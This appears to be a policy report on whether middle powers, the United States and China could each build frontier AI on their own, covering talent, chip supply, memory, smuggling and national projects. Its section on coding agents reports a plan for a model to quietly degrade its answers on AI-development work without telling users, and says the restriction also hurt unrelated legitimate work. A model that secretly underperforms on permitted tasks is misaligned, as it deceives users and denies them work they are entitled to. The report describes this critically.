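Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They conclude that middle powers could "call home" a large share of them by offering good salaries and an inspiring project.

The figure is based on the 100 most-cited people who used the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar on 25 October 2025. It includes everyone among them who either works outside the two countries or comes from outside them. An Indian-born researcher who has worked in California for thirty years therefore counts towards the 87, and would also count towards an American total built the same way. The figure shows that middle powers have connections with most of these researchers, but not how many already work there or would consider going back. The 87 are also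 spread over many countries, so no single state could call on more than a fraction of them.

Citations are also a flawed measure. They accumulate over a career, so the list favours people who published important work ten or twenty years ago. Researchers choose their own label, and many engineers at the leading laboratories publish little or nothing. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code. OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret what they learned last year about keeping a hundred thousand chips working on one model, so that work earns no citations.

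Judging by national figures, publishing research and building models also seem to be different skills. China leads the world in total citations and had 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, but it released 30 notable models in 2025 while the United States released 50. South Korea released five and all of Europe released two, although Germany alone has eight times as many AI authors and inventors as South Korea.

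Zeki, a data company that identifies people by their papers, code and models, counts those authors and inventors. Its count is broader and more useful, but it leaves out China.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 |
| India | 50,460 |
| Germany | 48,520 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 |
| Canada | 31,450 |
| France | 18,820 |
| Japan | 6,280 |
| South Korea | 5,960 |
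| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 |

Japan's number looks too low for a country of its size and industry, and the method may miss people who publish in Japanese or work at large firms. Germany, Britain, Canada and France together have about 60% as many as the United States. Even the Emirates have more than the 3,000 engineers in Leicht's plan. A shortage of people who know machine learning won't stop any of the larger states.

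### Hiring people who have done it before

Very few of those people have helped build a frontier model, and most who have work for American companies. Leicht therefore wants his 3,000 engineers to come largely from the leading laboratories. He calls this "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", because people take working methods with them when they change jobs. American laboratories also rely on this movement of staff. California doesn't enforce agreements that forbid staff to join a competitor, so a technique that works at one company soon spreads to others.

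The French developer Mistral shows how fast this can work. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in 2023, and it released a good small model within about five months. But three years later it is still below California's threshold for a frontier model. Abecassis and colleagues count Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that developers can use clever methods to get close to the frontier for less money. Both companies are followers, and a few dozen people with the right experience may be enough for a follower.

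Parity needs more senior researchers, and money alone may not attract them. Leicht's 150 would cost about $1 billion a year, less than 1% of the project's yearly budget, so the project could easily afford to double their pay. Meta has already tried something similar, offering leading researchers packages in the tens of millions of dollars, with far more compute than any middle power has. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that Meta still seemed to be struggling, partly because it had too few leading researchers. Outsiders can't be sure of the reason, but the example suggests that good researchers choose employers by who else works there. Leicht thinks so too, and would recruit about seven respected founders before anyone else. He would avoid building on existing firms like Mistral, because he believes top researchers see them as having already lost.

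Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone, but arrivals still slightly exceeded departures in 2025. Canada, Germany and India lost more people than they gained, while Saudi Arabia and Denmark had small gains. So American companies are attracting fewer newcomers but mostly keeping their existing staff, whom a new project needs.

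Britain lost control of its best laboratory, DeepMind, when Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million. Chatham House blames the sale for a steady flow of British researchers to the United States and out of universities. But DeepMind still has its headquarters in London, and most of its staff stayed. A British project could recruit there without anyone having to relocate, although it would be bidding against Google.

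American policy could make it easier or harder for other states to recruit researchers from American laboratories. The June directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a French or Indian engineer who can't use the tools at work has a good reason to consider another offer. But a government willing to treat an employee's use of a model as an export might also try to stop that employee from taking training methods to a foreign state project. Leicht expects hiring to become a less effective way to acquire these methods anyway, because laboratories are dividing their work so that fewer people know the whole process, which gives interested states a reason to hire early.

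### Agents that a competitor can refuse to sell

A new project would have no good AI agents of its own to write and run its code, so it would have to get them from the companies it was trying to match. Leicht considers this the hardest part of recruiting.

In June 2026 one of those companies, Anthropic, restricted this kind of help. It limited its Fable 5 model's usefulness for "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips, according to a passage from its release document quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*. Anthropic planned to make the answers worse without telling the user, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Researchers were furious. Within two days the company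 apologised and promised to make the limits visible, but it kept them (The Next Web, 2026).

These limits were crude. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the model was doing worse at the firm's work on running models efficiently, even though that work wasn't an attempt to build a competitor. The limits may still have been effective. Chinese developers had long found ways around Anthropic's ban on users in China, but Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the South China Morning Post that they might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable 5 to speed up their own models.

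The American government's June order against the same model also cut off American customers, which made the order expensive and probably helped to shorten it. Other countries may not keep that protection. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality. Once companies have such controls, Washington can cut off one country without cutting off Americans.

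A refusal would also stop a state from training its models on the leading models' answers. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin again quotes Chan, who expects American efforts against distillation to slow the smaller updates that Chinese laboratories release between major models. Such efforts would probably also slow the smaller updates of a state project that relied on distillation.

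A state could partly make up for the loss by buying from a company that wants to look friendlier than Anthropic, or by offering to run a supplier's agents in its own data centres while compute is scarce. Both options depend on the seller not taking the project seriously and the US government not intervening. An open-weight model is a safer substitute because no one can switch it off. If open coding agents lag by the same six to seven months as the best open model did on hacking, a project starting in October 2026 would have roughly the agents that OpenAI's researchers had that spring.

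How bad that would be depends on how fast agents are improving. OpenAI's researchers have been doubling their spending on agents every month, which comes to about 64-fold over six months. Some of that growth must come from people learning to use a new tool, but spending wouldn't rise that fast unless agents were also getting much more useful. A project content to follow can accept the handicap, but one aiming for parity would need extra people to make up for a growing gap in research speed, and it would have fewer people to begin with. Leicht hopes the problem will go away once the project has a good model and can use it as its own agent. That is reasonable, but the project would have to get most of the way to a good model without that help.

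### What four years can buy

A large middle power can get the electricity it needs in four years, and perhaps the first gigawatt in two, if it starts work on sites and grid connections before it has the chips. Germany, Japan, Britain and France could each borrow the first $500 billion, and Norway and the Emirates could take it from savings. But customer revenue would have to fund the fifth year, and none of these states can guarantee that. A state can hire engineers, and it can hire some of the people who have built frontier models if their employers and the American government let them go. The best coding agents are the only part of the workforce that a rival can withdraw within hours, so a state that has left a joint project should plan to do without them.

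## How self-sufficient the United States and China are

The United States and China have the money, electricity and researchers that a middle power would struggle to assemble. Goldman Sachs projected that the big American data-centre companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026 and their four main Chinese counterparts about $102 billion, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026). Even the Chinese sum exceeds the $70 to 75 billion a year that Leicht budgets for chips and data centres, though part of it pays for other things. China also added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China. The self-sufficiency of both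 states depends mainly on how long a program would last without foreign chips and parts.

### What the United States buys abroad

In January 2026, 94% of American imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes, came from Taiwan, according to the economic consultancy Chmura. TSMC's factory in Arizona could replace only a small part of that supply, and its chips would still need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mostly from South Korean firms. Even Micron, the American maker, produces most of its memory in Asia. Any new American chip factory would also need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML.

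The United States also depends on China for simpler parts. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) estimates that China controls about half of world production of printed circuit boards, on which manufacturers mount chips and other components. Losing those boards would probably halt American electronics manufacturing in several sectors, and AI servers need them too. The consultancy Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that American debates focus on chips, models and cloud computing, where the United States is strong, and neglect raw materials and components. That warning is fair when applied to a supply cut-off, but Rhodium Group's other concerns, such as 6G networks and consumer devices, are more about who sells AI to the world than who can build it.

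The allied suppliers have little reason to cut off the United States. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and ASML's most advanced machines use light sources that it makes in San Diego. A Chinese blockade or takeover of Taiwan is a more realistic danger. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that, without earlier investment in factories elsewhere, the United States would generally have no good response to China's unification with Taiwan, whether peaceful or contested.

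### How long American chips would last

If all chip deliveries stopped at the end of 2026, the United States would have about 41 million H100-equivalents, some of them not yet installed. It had about 14 million at the end of 2025. The estimate assumes that world sales reach 35 million in 2026 and that the United States gets 78% of them, as it did in the first half of the year.

OpenAI would have 4.4 million chips if its compute grew 2.5-fold in 2026, or 7 million if it quadrupled. If a developer of that size could use up to half of the national stock, it could keep quadrupling its compute each year until autumn 2027, or keep growing it 2.5-fold a year until autumn 2028. The US government might need emergency powers to arrange this, because the developer would have to take chips from other laboratories, cloud customers and advertising systems.

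After that, the developer could continue to train models, but its compute would stop growing. If chips last five years, the 27 million delivered in 2026 would run until 2031. To overtake the Americans, a rival would need its own supply of chips. The loss of TSMC would stop deliveries of Nvidia and Google chips to everyone, and China would be the only country with a large source that doesn't depend on TSMC. On the most optimistic projection for Huawei's production, explained below, China might have about 25 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, slightly fewer than those 27 million.

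An American program could probably stay ahead for about four years after its chip supply was completely cut off, though it would progress much more slowly than it does now. That is enough to count as a solo program at frontier parity. The estimate assumes that whatever stopped the chips did not also damage American data centres or cut off their spare parts.

### Which country a chip shortage would hurt more

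Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through the economy using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. It then modelled the effects of a shock in Taiwan and of decoupling, in which countries stop trading with each other.

This method measures the exposure of a whole economy, including factories that put chips in cars and phones. China assembles much of the world's electronics, which may explain much of the difference. For AI alone, a sudden loss of Taiwan's chips would reduce new compute more for the United States than for China, because export controls already stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies.

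A break between the two countries would hurt China more than the United States. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress forecast that Chinese companies would have access to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, with about 65% of that capacity coming from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews. American developers don't depend on Chinese AI chips, although losing access to Chinese circuit boards would hurt them.

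### Huawei's 1.5 million chips

A Chinese program that lost access to American chips would depend mostly on Huawei, which makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute. Epoch AI estimates how many Ascend chips Huawei can produce based on the available memory, because memory is the component in shortest supply. Each of the three Ascend models in production in 2026 uses a different kind of memory.

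| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

In the last column, each 950 counts as half an H100 and each 910C as 0.76, which gives a total very close to Epoch AI's 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei will make a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power, so its total computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share reaches 6%.

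Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants to keep the export controls, but his December 2025 forecast, made with a different method, agrees with Epoch AI's. *China's AI Chip Deficit* combined Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans with assumptions about production and put Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire considered those assumptions very generous to Huawei, but the 800,000 chips he assumed for 2025 are close to the 805,000 that SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* counts.

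China could not have made all of these chips alone. Besides foreign memory, the 910C has often contained processors that TSMC made. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly produced nearly 3 million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Without the 910C and the smuggled memory, Huawei's output in 2026 would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's.

Three-quarters of that remainder is the 950PR, which Huawei designed for processing users' prompts, a stage of running a model that needs less memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves between memory and processor). The 950DT is better suited to training, but Huawei could make only 120,000 H100-equivalents of it in 2026 if it relied on Chinese HBM alone.

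### What Chinese memory can support

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect. Huawei used up much of its share in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026. Production will then depend on smuggling and on two Chinese makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

Epoch AI forecasts that Chinese HBM would support almost 1 million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. The forecast starts with the number of silicon wafers CXMT uses for HBM, which SemiAnalysis expects to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that XMC adds a tenth as much as CXMT makes. It also assumes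 that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

Huawei's share stays low because its chips are improving more slowly than Nvidia's. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total computing power is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much memory but nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total is still about 100 times Huawei's.

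Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. TSMC can therefore fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC. CNAS also estimates, according to Heffernan, that only 26% of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90% at TSMC. Huawei plans to compensate by putting more silicon into each chip and later by stacking layers of circuits. But its first stacked Ascend chip is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's, and the chip it plans for late 2028 would only come close to one that Nvidia released in late 2024.

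Huawei also links many more chips into each system than Nvidia does, which can partly make up for its weaker chips. Its planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster would join 64 groups of 8,192 chips, or about 524,000 of the 950DT (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster*, 2025). Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 of those chips in 2026. Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often treat Chinese ambitions as achievements, and the SuperCluster is a good example.

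The 1% figure for 2028 is a low estimate because it leaves out smuggled memory and chips such as the 950PR that use slower memory. Epoch AI modeled an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers. That would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese production could grow much faster after 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese memory makers together process 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, roughly seven to ten times OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Nvidia's output in 2028 would still be about seven times as large.

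### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have relied heavily on chips they weren't allowed to buy. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two sets of evidence to estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, making up about a third of all the compute in the country.

The first source of evidence is indictments and press investigations into chips that left the legal supply chain. These cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, half of them from one American prosecution over $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers. Some allegations may be false, and many smugglers never get caught. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade, and this method gives an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

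The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI combines the two estimates to get 660,000. If the true number were at the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. The agreement between the two methods supports the estimate only modestly, because both rely on press investigations and may count some of the same chips.

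ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up a fifth of China's total compute but a third of what Chinese laboratories can use to train their most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The share is higher for advanced models because foreign data centres offer much larger clusters than domestic chips do. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Chinese companies can get Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them.

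If China were cut off, it would immediately lose access to the chips it rents, and it would need new smuggling routes to replace its smuggled chips as they wore out.

### A data centre in Inner Mongolia

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is among the largest data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, about 7% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimated how much power the site could use from the cooling equipment in satellite images, checked that figure against the substation and backup generators, and used it to estimate the number of chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the result as about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model.

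The campus cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent, around twice Leicht's price. It draws 170 megawatts, about twice as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's fleet. China has enough money and electricity for Huawei to build a Chinese Colossus 2, but not enough chips.

But Horinger is large enough for a follower. By the earlier estimate, a follower needs 3 to 4% of OpenAI's research compute. That would be 104,000 to 140,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 if OpenAI's compute quadrupled during the year. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 in December and 141,000 in early 2028. If the leaders kept growing, the campus would soon be too small, and a follower would have to combine it with other sites.

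### How far behind Chinese models are

China's models are much closer to the frontier than its compute is. Since 2023 they have trailed American models by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI reports that the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The Institute for Progress and 80,000 Hours put the current gap at about six and a half months.

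On Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, the gap looks smaller still. The best American model scored 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to Stanford figures in Heffernan. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. But many everyday questions are too easy to distinguish strong models, so the capabilities index and difficult tests, such as the simulated network attack on which Kimi K3 fell well behind, are better guides for a frontier program.

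The Institute for Progress tried to estimate how much of this performance comes from distillation. It says the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, which by itself should give American models a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese developers have made up roughly half of that lead by training on the outputs of American models. Toner (2026) told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported detecting such efforts. According to Lin, Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's design instead.

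Chinese laboratories probably keep up partly by means other than distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says that a laboratory with little compute can also invent better methods or copy those of the leaders. Copying would also become harder if American companies became more secretive, but after a cut-off Chinese researchers would still have the methods they had invented or already learned. Thirteen months is therefore a plausible estimate of China's lag without distillation at today's ratio of compute, and the lag could perhaps be shorter.

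Chinese developers have less income than their American rivals to pay for larger models. According to Epoch AI, the six leading Chinese firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They sell consumer apps, model access, licences, and services to companies and governments, and some earn money indirectly through cloud services and advertising. 80,000 Hours points out that most of them give away their best models, which makes those models hard to charge for. Low revenue is a smaller problem for China than for a middle power because Beijing could pay for a national program itself. But it does make the laboratories more dependent on the state or on a rich parent company.

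### Training on Ascend chips

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI says Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's. McGuire reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, Huawei's Ascend 910C achieved about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* rates the 910C slightly below the H20 for training. The H20 is Nvidia's weaker chip for China.

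Other developers have trained models on Chinese chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) names iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, as the first language model reportedly trained entirely on them. iFlytek followed it a year later with a reasoning model. Huawei has also trained its own models, but the runs it had disclosed by mid-2025 used only several thousand chips. Over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 that Blablová and Rahman examined had used Western hardware.

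More recently, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported that Chinese chips were running popular models and beginning to power training runs. According to Heffernan, Chinese regulators have also told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic chips. More developers will therefore have to work with Huawei's software and report its faults. Nvidia's software improved in much the same way, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's could too. R2's failure shows that training on Ascend chips was unreliable, but Huawei may still be able to fix the problems.

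### Whether China can hold its place alone

There is a strong case that China could follow the frontier alone. It has experienced laboratories, plenty of power and a government that can pay for the effort. Even without foreign parts, Chinese chip production in 2026 is several times what a follower needs, if the slower chips prove usable for training. China's stock of chips is spread over many competing companies, but Beijing could give much more of it to one laboratory, which would matter more than another year of Huawei's production growth.

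The case against China's self-sufficiency depends on the next two years. If China lost its rented chips and all new foreign supplies at the end of 2026, it would keep about 3.6 million of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents it could use in October. Huawei might add 2 million by the end of 2028, bringing the total to about 5.6 million, only a fifth more than before the cut-off. The American stock would have grown about fivefold or sixfold by then, widening the gap from 16-fold to 70- or 80-fold. If a 16-fold gap puts China 13 months behind, each doubling adds a little over three months, and its lag without distillation would grow to about 20 months. Chinese laboratories would still produce good models, but they would fall further behind the frontier.

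This calculation is rough, because nobody has observed a 70-fold gap between serious competitors. The trend could also change after 2028. If Nvidia's output doubled in both 2029 and 2030, it would reach about 400 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's optimistic projection for Huawei would be 3 to 4.5% of that. Huawei's share would return to about today's level, this time using Chinese memory. The gap might then stop growing, with China perhaps one and a half to two years behind.

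China could develop AI on its own, but it would trail the United States, and its position would probably get worse before it improved. If it lost access to American chips and the outputs of American models, a large Chinese program could still train useful models, but keeping the lag to six or seven months would be much harder.

The first real test may come in 2027. Under the November rule, some foreign data centres have until 17 February to license their existing rentals to Chinese companies, according to Lin. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 has already missed its expected November release. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all its overseas compute could stretch the gap between the company's major releases from roughly six months to more than a year. ChinaTalk doubts that Washington will enforce the rule. If it does, and Chinese models still trail by about seven months at the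 end of 2027, the pessimistic forecast is probably wrong. If the lag exceeds a year, foreign chips mattered as much as the American estimates suggest.

A leading Chinese model trained entirely on tens of thousands of Ascend chips would be even better evidence, especially if its developer could show that it hadn't used American models' outputs. CXMT's production will help show whether China could do this repeatedly. According to Heffernan, the company has only begun small-scale production of HBM3E, the generation of memory most widely used in early 2026. If CXMT is using about 55,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2027 and most of that memory works, Huawei will be on the path that Epoch AI projects. If it falls well short, China will rely on its existing chips for longer, and those from 2023 and 2024 will be wearing out before production rises sharply.

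## The other candidates, country by country

China could follow the frontier on its own because it has experienced labs and makes some of its own chips. Many other governments want at least part of that capability. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries other than the United States and China, up from one in January 2023.

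Few of these projects resemble a frontier program. Two-fifths of the countries back only one project. CNAS judges that every model the countries have trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Small models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's models.

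### Where the money has gone

In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which has data to June 2026, ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed investment. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds, a slightly smaller share than in April's first edition. But the investment totals combine roadmaps, signed contracts and money already spent, because governments often don't distinguish between them.

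One Emirati entry is a government cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 Blackwell chips and a budget of $3.54 billion. That is almost $900,000 a chip, about nine times Leicht's price for an installed one, so most of the money must be for other things. Oracle, an American company, runs the cloud.

More than 60% of the projects have disclosed a foreign partner, down from about 70% in April. Governments may be getting more independent, or they may be disclosing less about their suppliers. Four-fifths of the disclosed partnerships include an American company, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that partner countries can choose how an AI system is set up while its chips, cloud and best models stay under American control.

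*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the Emirates that most countries can't achieve full independence and should aim for "managed interdependence", building up some parts of the supply chain and finding partners for the rest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that such countries may care more about adopting AI quickly than about making their own. That is sensible for a government that wants good AI services, but it wouldn't help one that wanted to leave a joint project and build alone.

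### What each state would need

By the earlier estimate, a follower needed 26,000 to 35,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It will need 65,000 to 140,000 at the end of 2026, depending on whether OpenAI's compute grows 2.5-fold or fourfold this year. To last two more years without chip deliveries, a follower that couldn't make its own chips would need a stock of at least 400,000 at the slower growth rate and up to 2.2 million at the faster one.

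None of these states could reach parity alone. At the end of 2026, OpenAI will have 2.2 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents for research and training, which is half of its compute. All countries outside the United States and China had a combined total of about 3.6 million at the end of 2025, and American companies owned many of those.

Grok 4 is a reasonable guide for the least ambitious goal, matching the year-old frontier once, because it came out in July 2025. Under the earlier assumptions, a training run of that size takes about 560 million H100-hours, or 64,000 H100-equivalents running for a year. Better methods would reduce the compute needed, but experiments would add to it.

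The table's ratings for electricity and money are based on what a follower needs. Chip numbers are in H100-equivalents. They are rough because few governments publish an inventory.

| State | Own chips, late 2026 | Replacements after a cut-off | Electricity | Money | Laboratory | Following alone | Matching the year-old frontier once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Tens of thousands | Samsung and SK hynix | Enough | Enough | Several, all behind Mistral | Possible by about 2030 | Likely |
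| France | Up to 34,500 at Mistral | None | Large surplus | Enough | Mistral | Only while deliveries continue | Likely |
| Japan | At least 20,000 | Rapidus, still unproven | Enough | Enough | Several small ones | Not before 2030 | Possible |
| UAE | Up to 87,500 approved | None | Enough | Plenty | Two institutes | Only with American consent | Possible |
| Britain | Several thousand in public hands | None | Expensive | Enough | Google owns the best one | No | Possible |
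| India | Up to 38,000 chips, widely shared | None | Enough | Enough | Sarvam and BharatGen | No | Possible later |
| Canada | Several thousand | None | Cheap | Enough | Cohere | No | Possible |
| Saudi Arabia | About 15,000 arriving | None | Cheap | Plenty | HUMAIN, inexperienced | No | Unlikely |
| Taiwan | Several thousand | TSMC, with American tools | Tight | Enough | Small | No | Unlikely |
| Israel | Several thousand | None | Enough | Enough | Mostly American employers | No | Possible |
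| Russia | Few, partly smuggled | Perhaps China | Plenty | Strained by war | Sber and Yandex | No | Unlikely |

### France and the European Union

The best model from outside the United States and China is Large 4, from the French company Mistral, which presented it in October 2026 and published its weights at the end of the month. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview scored 38 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 46. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index in late September with 58.

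These scores are comparable because they all come from version 4.3 of the index or minor revisions of it. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October, with two new tests and three upgraded ones. On Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page, the preview now has 25 and the finished Large 4 has 26. The preview almost certainly lost 13 points because the tests got harder, so its new score isn't comparable with Claude's 58. The index is also mainly in English, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which makes it a poor guide to how well national models handle Arabic or Korean.

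Mistral is a follower, and a weaker one than its Chinese competitors. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 with about a third as many parameters as Mistral's Large 4, and Xiaomi's model completes the index's tasks for roughly a ninth of the price. Large 4 is also small by American standards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment. About 50 billion of Large 4's trillion parameters are active at a time, so it would need more than 300 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A large South Korean model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens.

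Mistral advertises Large 4 as the best open-weight model for coding. The model's hacking results are good but uneven. It solved 82% of the tasks on one test, more than any other model Tom's Hardware lists, but only 16% on another, where Xiaomi's model solved 26%. Its overall hacking score is higher than those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only because those two refused some of the tasks. This performance may be good enough for many buyers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models.

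Mistral has started buying its own chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks, none of them American, for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of capacity. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the full site would be equivalent to 34,500 H100s. That is about what a follower needed at the end of 2025, but only a quarter to a half of what one will need at the end of 2026.

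Mistral wants 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027. At the same density, that would be about 157,000 H100-equivalents. A follower will need at least 163,000 by then, and up to 560,000 if OpenAI's compute keeps quadrupling. Newer chips would fit more computing power into 200 megawatts, so Mistral may keep up if compute grows at the slower rate. But it would have no reserve and would start falling behind within months of a cut-off.

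Public supercomputers wouldn't help much. Germany's JUPITER, the largest in Europe, has about 24,000 chips comparable to the H100, and scientists use much of its time. The newest part of France's Adastra supercomputer has 112 AMD chips, according to CNAS.

The European Union plans to build AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The European Commission proposed four or five of them in February 2025. In June 2025 it said it had received 76 expressions of interest, with planned purchases of at least 3 million chips in total. That matches Leicht's figure, but the expressions of interest are not binding. The tender that opened in July 2026 is for up to seven sites.

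Seven gigafactories with Blackwell-class chips would have about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At Leicht's prices they would cost $64 to 70 billion. The €10 billion of public money would cover about a sixth of that, and private investors would have to pay the rest and find customers for the computing time. Because of the current queue for chips, most of the hardware would probably arrive in 2028 or later.

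France could count only on the sites on its own soil. One gigafactory would have about 240,000 H100-equivalents, enough to follow the frontier until late 2027 or early 2028 if OpenAI's compute grows at the slower rate. A government could take the gigafactory over in an emergency, but it might already be too small by the time it was running.

France also has a large electricity surplus, enough money to fund an AI effort that trails the frontier, and a laboratory that can train a trillion-parameter model. But Europe has no maker of high-bandwidth memory and no European-owned factory for advanced processors. ASML could supply machines for such a factory, but building it would take years. If the United States stopped chip deliveries, France's share of the world's chips would shrink.

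### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in hosting American compute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi the largest such project outside the United States. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the first part of the campus, Stargate UAE.

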